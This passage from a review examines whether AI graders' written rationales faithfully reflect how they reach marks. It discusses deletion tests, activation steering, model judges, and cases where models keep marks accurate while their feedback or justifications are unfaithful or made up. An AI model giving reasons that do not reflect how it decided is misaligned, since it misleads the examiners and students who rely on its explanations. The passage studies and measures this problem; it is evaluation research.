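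Errors in the data can produce the reverse case, a sound reason with a mark that counts as wrong. One answer on acid rain reads, in full, "In order to replicate this procedures, you would need to". A human marker gave it 3, but ChatGPT gave it 0 because it was incomplete and contained no relevant information, which is true of the text ChatGPT received. The rest of the answer was probably lost after the human marked it. QWK penalises this three-point disagreement heavily, so ChatGPT's measured agreement falls even though its reason is correct.

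### Human reasons and human preferences

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares models' reasons with an examiner's, using emails that 30 US college students had written in Chinese. The examiner and seven models each marked every email from 0 to 6 and explained the mark. The researchers turned each rationale into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors' directions were, with 1 meaning the same direction.

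| Model | QWK with the examiner | Similarity, same mark | Similarity, marks one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Hua and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models whose marks agree better with the examiner's also give reasons more like the examiner's. GPT-4o's marks agreed best, but its reasons ranked only in the middle for similarity. The most similar reasons came from o1, whose marks had mediocre agreement. Across the seven models, the two rankings are almost unrelated (rank correlation about −0.1). For six of the seven, the reasons were more similar when the marks differed by a point than when they matched.

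The measure may be too crude to settle the question. Two rationales about grammar can have similar vectors even if one praises the grammar and the other criticises it. The researchers also removed common words before the comparison, using a standard list that includes "not". A second examiner marked the emails, but that examiner's reasons weren't available, so nobody knows how similar two people's rationales would have been.

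Asking people which rationale they prefer measures something different. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), who are not the King's group, studied human choices between chatbot replies, mostly to mathematical and logical questions, in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. Three language models rated the replies on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers rated a sample. The team then trained a model to predict the human choices from these ratings. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were generally the best predictors. Faithfulness was among the top five predictors in only one of the eight combinations of rater and dataset.

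Readers can't see how a model reached its answer, so it makes sense that faithfulness had little influence on their choices. This result agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human ratings measure plausibility. It also suggests that the preference for AERA over ChatGPT is evidence that AERA's rationales looked more accurate, but not that they showed how AERA reached its marks.

### Testing faithfulness by changing the evidence

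The commonest test of faithfulness deletes the evidence that an explanation cites and measures how much the model's output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for one version, comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Here x is the student's answer, R is the cited text, and s is the score, such as a probability, that the model assigns to its original output. Suppose a grader gives the osmosis answer 1 point with probability 0.80 and cites the line on osmosis. If deleting that line lowers that probability to 0.25, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the probability stays near 0.80, the line had little effect on the mark and the explanation is probably unfaithful.

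A drop could also come from the deletion itself, since the answer is now shorter and may read oddly. A researcher should also delete a passage of similar length that the rationale does not cite. If that lowered the probability by 0.50, the grader might be responding to length. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested three models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted, and compared removing evidence with removing neutral text from the same 93 papers. The main analysis found no detectable difference for any of the models. Without the neutral deletions, a researcher could have mistaken the models' reactions to a cut for sensitivity to evidence.

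In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) used deletion tests on models that rate teaching quality from classroom transcripts. They compared sentences selected by SHAP with those in rationales written by language models. Deleting the sentences SHAP selected typically changed the ratings more, and more coherently. Those sentences also transferred well to other scoring models, while the rationales had only a limited and inconsistent effect.

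The test somewhat favours SHAP, because SHAP also works by removing parts of the input. The result still matters for graders, because a written rationale may cite evidence that a teacher would accept but that the scoring model barely used.

To test a claim that something is missing from an answer, the researcher has to add the missing point and see whether the mark rises. Neither deletion nor highlighting can test such a claim.

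### Testing whether the mark follows the reasons

Another test is to change the rationale and check whether the mark changes too. This can't work on AERA or the trained Mixtral, because they normally give the mark before the rationale. It can work on a grader that reasons first, as in the experiments by Cahlik and colleagues, where changing a model's record of decisions nearly always changed its answer.

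DARS provides the closest evidence from student work. Its reasoner followed the critic's advice 97% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong, so its revised marks clearly depended on the critic's text. But the study didn't alter the reasoner's own rationale in a controlled way, and it doesn't show what determined the first mark.

In 2023, Li and colleagues used a weaker check on ChatGPT. They trained a classifier to predict ChatGPT's mark from its rationale alone, and the classifier was right for 87% to 99% of answers, depending on the question. They took this as a sign that the rationales were somewhat faithful. However, a classifier can predict the mark from a rationale like "matches two key elements" regardless of how ChatGPT arrived at that mark.

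In a related check, they trained LongT5 to predict ChatGPT's marks with and without its rationales. Adding the rationale raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on question 2, 11 on question 1 and 2 on question 5, but lowered it by 1 on question 6. ChatGPT's marks on questions 5 and 6 were already fairly predictable from the students' answers alone. Both checks measure whether the rationale is consistent with the mark, and a made-up justification could also be consistent with it.

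### How rubric criteria affect scores inside a model

A rationale for an essay mark often names one criterion, such as weak grammar. Such a rationale is faithful only if grammar had its own effect on the mark. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for these separate effects inside 25 open base models with 0.1 to 10 billion parameters. The models scored 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. The tasks ranged from short answers to full essays.

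The researchers first tried to predict the human marks from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Using each model's best layer, they could explain an average of 77% of the variation in marks on the essays, 63% on opinion emails and 43% on short answers. The share explained was typically about a third lower in the final layer. The models therefore contained information about quality, but they may not have used it.

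Next, Huang and colleagues had a language model damage 26 good responses on one criterion at a time, producing 104 altered versions. To damage grammar, for example, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give". Two trained examiners identified the intended criterion in every case. The researchers averaged the differences in activations between the originals and the versions with damaged grammar to get a "direction" for grammar, and did the same for the other five criteria.

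They then steered a model by adding a direction to its activations while it scored a damaged response. If the criteria worked separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction would. But the matching direction raised scores by an average of only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, on scales that go up to 5 or 6. That difference was about 2% of the matching direction's effect. The directions for five of the six criteria could raise the score, but they were almost interchangeable.

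The more accurate models didn't show more separate control. Among the seven that agreed best with human marks, the advantage was still only 0.011 points. Such a grader could correctly say that an essay has poor grammar but be wrong to present grammar as a separate cause of the mark.

The result may partly reflect noise, because each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching direction's advantage rose to only 8% of its effect. The models may also have learned the habits of human markers, whose overall impression of an essay can influence their marks for every trait. More importantly, Huang and colleagues studied only base models, which had no training in following instructions or marking and wrote no rationales, so trained graders may behave differently. Even the best seven models had correlations with human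 marks below 0.8.

### What model judges notice

Checking rationales by hand is slow, so developers often ask another language model to do it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested how well this works for explanations of denied requests, including applications for benefits. Written rules determined every decision, so a program could work out exactly which changes would reverse it.

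In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model's explanation correctly gave the excess assets as a reason but left out the home, so a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused.

Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several causes. The table shows how often they rated the reasons 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. It also shows how well two of their ratings separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

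| Judge | Reasons rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Separation when asked if the reasons are correct | Separation when asked if acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Judges asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all of them. Many of the reasons were true, so the high pass rates are not themselves a mistake. But the correctness ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a real cause of the refusal from those that didn't, with a separation of 0.54 to 0.56. Asking about the outcome worked much better with two of the judges, though not with Qwen.

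Rubrics can create the same problem in marking. Question 5, for example, gives 1 mark for one key element and nothing extra for a second. If a student includes one, the rationale might correctly say that the answer left out mRNA leaving the nucleus, but adding it would leave the mark at 1. A developer could instead ask the judge what mark the student would get after adding the missing point, then check the reply by applying the rubric. Arunkumar did not study grading, so someone would need to test how well judges answer this question about students' work.

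### When accurate marks imply good reasons

Accuracy is most informative about a grader's reasons when a fixed rule calculates the mark from its stated judgements. Even then, errors can cancel and leave the mark right. The table shows how many right marks under question 5's rubric would rest on at least one wrong judgement if, as in the earlier example, a grader judged each of four key elements correctly 90% of the time.

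| Elements in the answer | Right marks with a wrong judgement behind them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 0% |

A correct mark guarantees correct reasons only when an answer contains none or all of the elements in the marking scheme. Question 6 has eleven elements and gives full marks for three, so a grader can correctly award 3 marks and still be wrong about several elements. Accuracy is therefore a better stand-in for rationale quality when the marking scheme has few elements and each one changes the mark.

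When a model writes both the mark and the rationale, the two can disagree. The most accurate label-first model in *e-SNLI* gave correct explanations only 35% of the time, and RLAES kept its marks accurate while its feedback got worse. Accuracy can still be a rough guide to the quality of the rationales when developers train a grader on rationales selected because they led to the right mark, as the King's group did, since this training can improve both. But examiners would need to check a sample of rationales, including some for correct marks, and even perfect accuracy would not show that the rationales were faithful.
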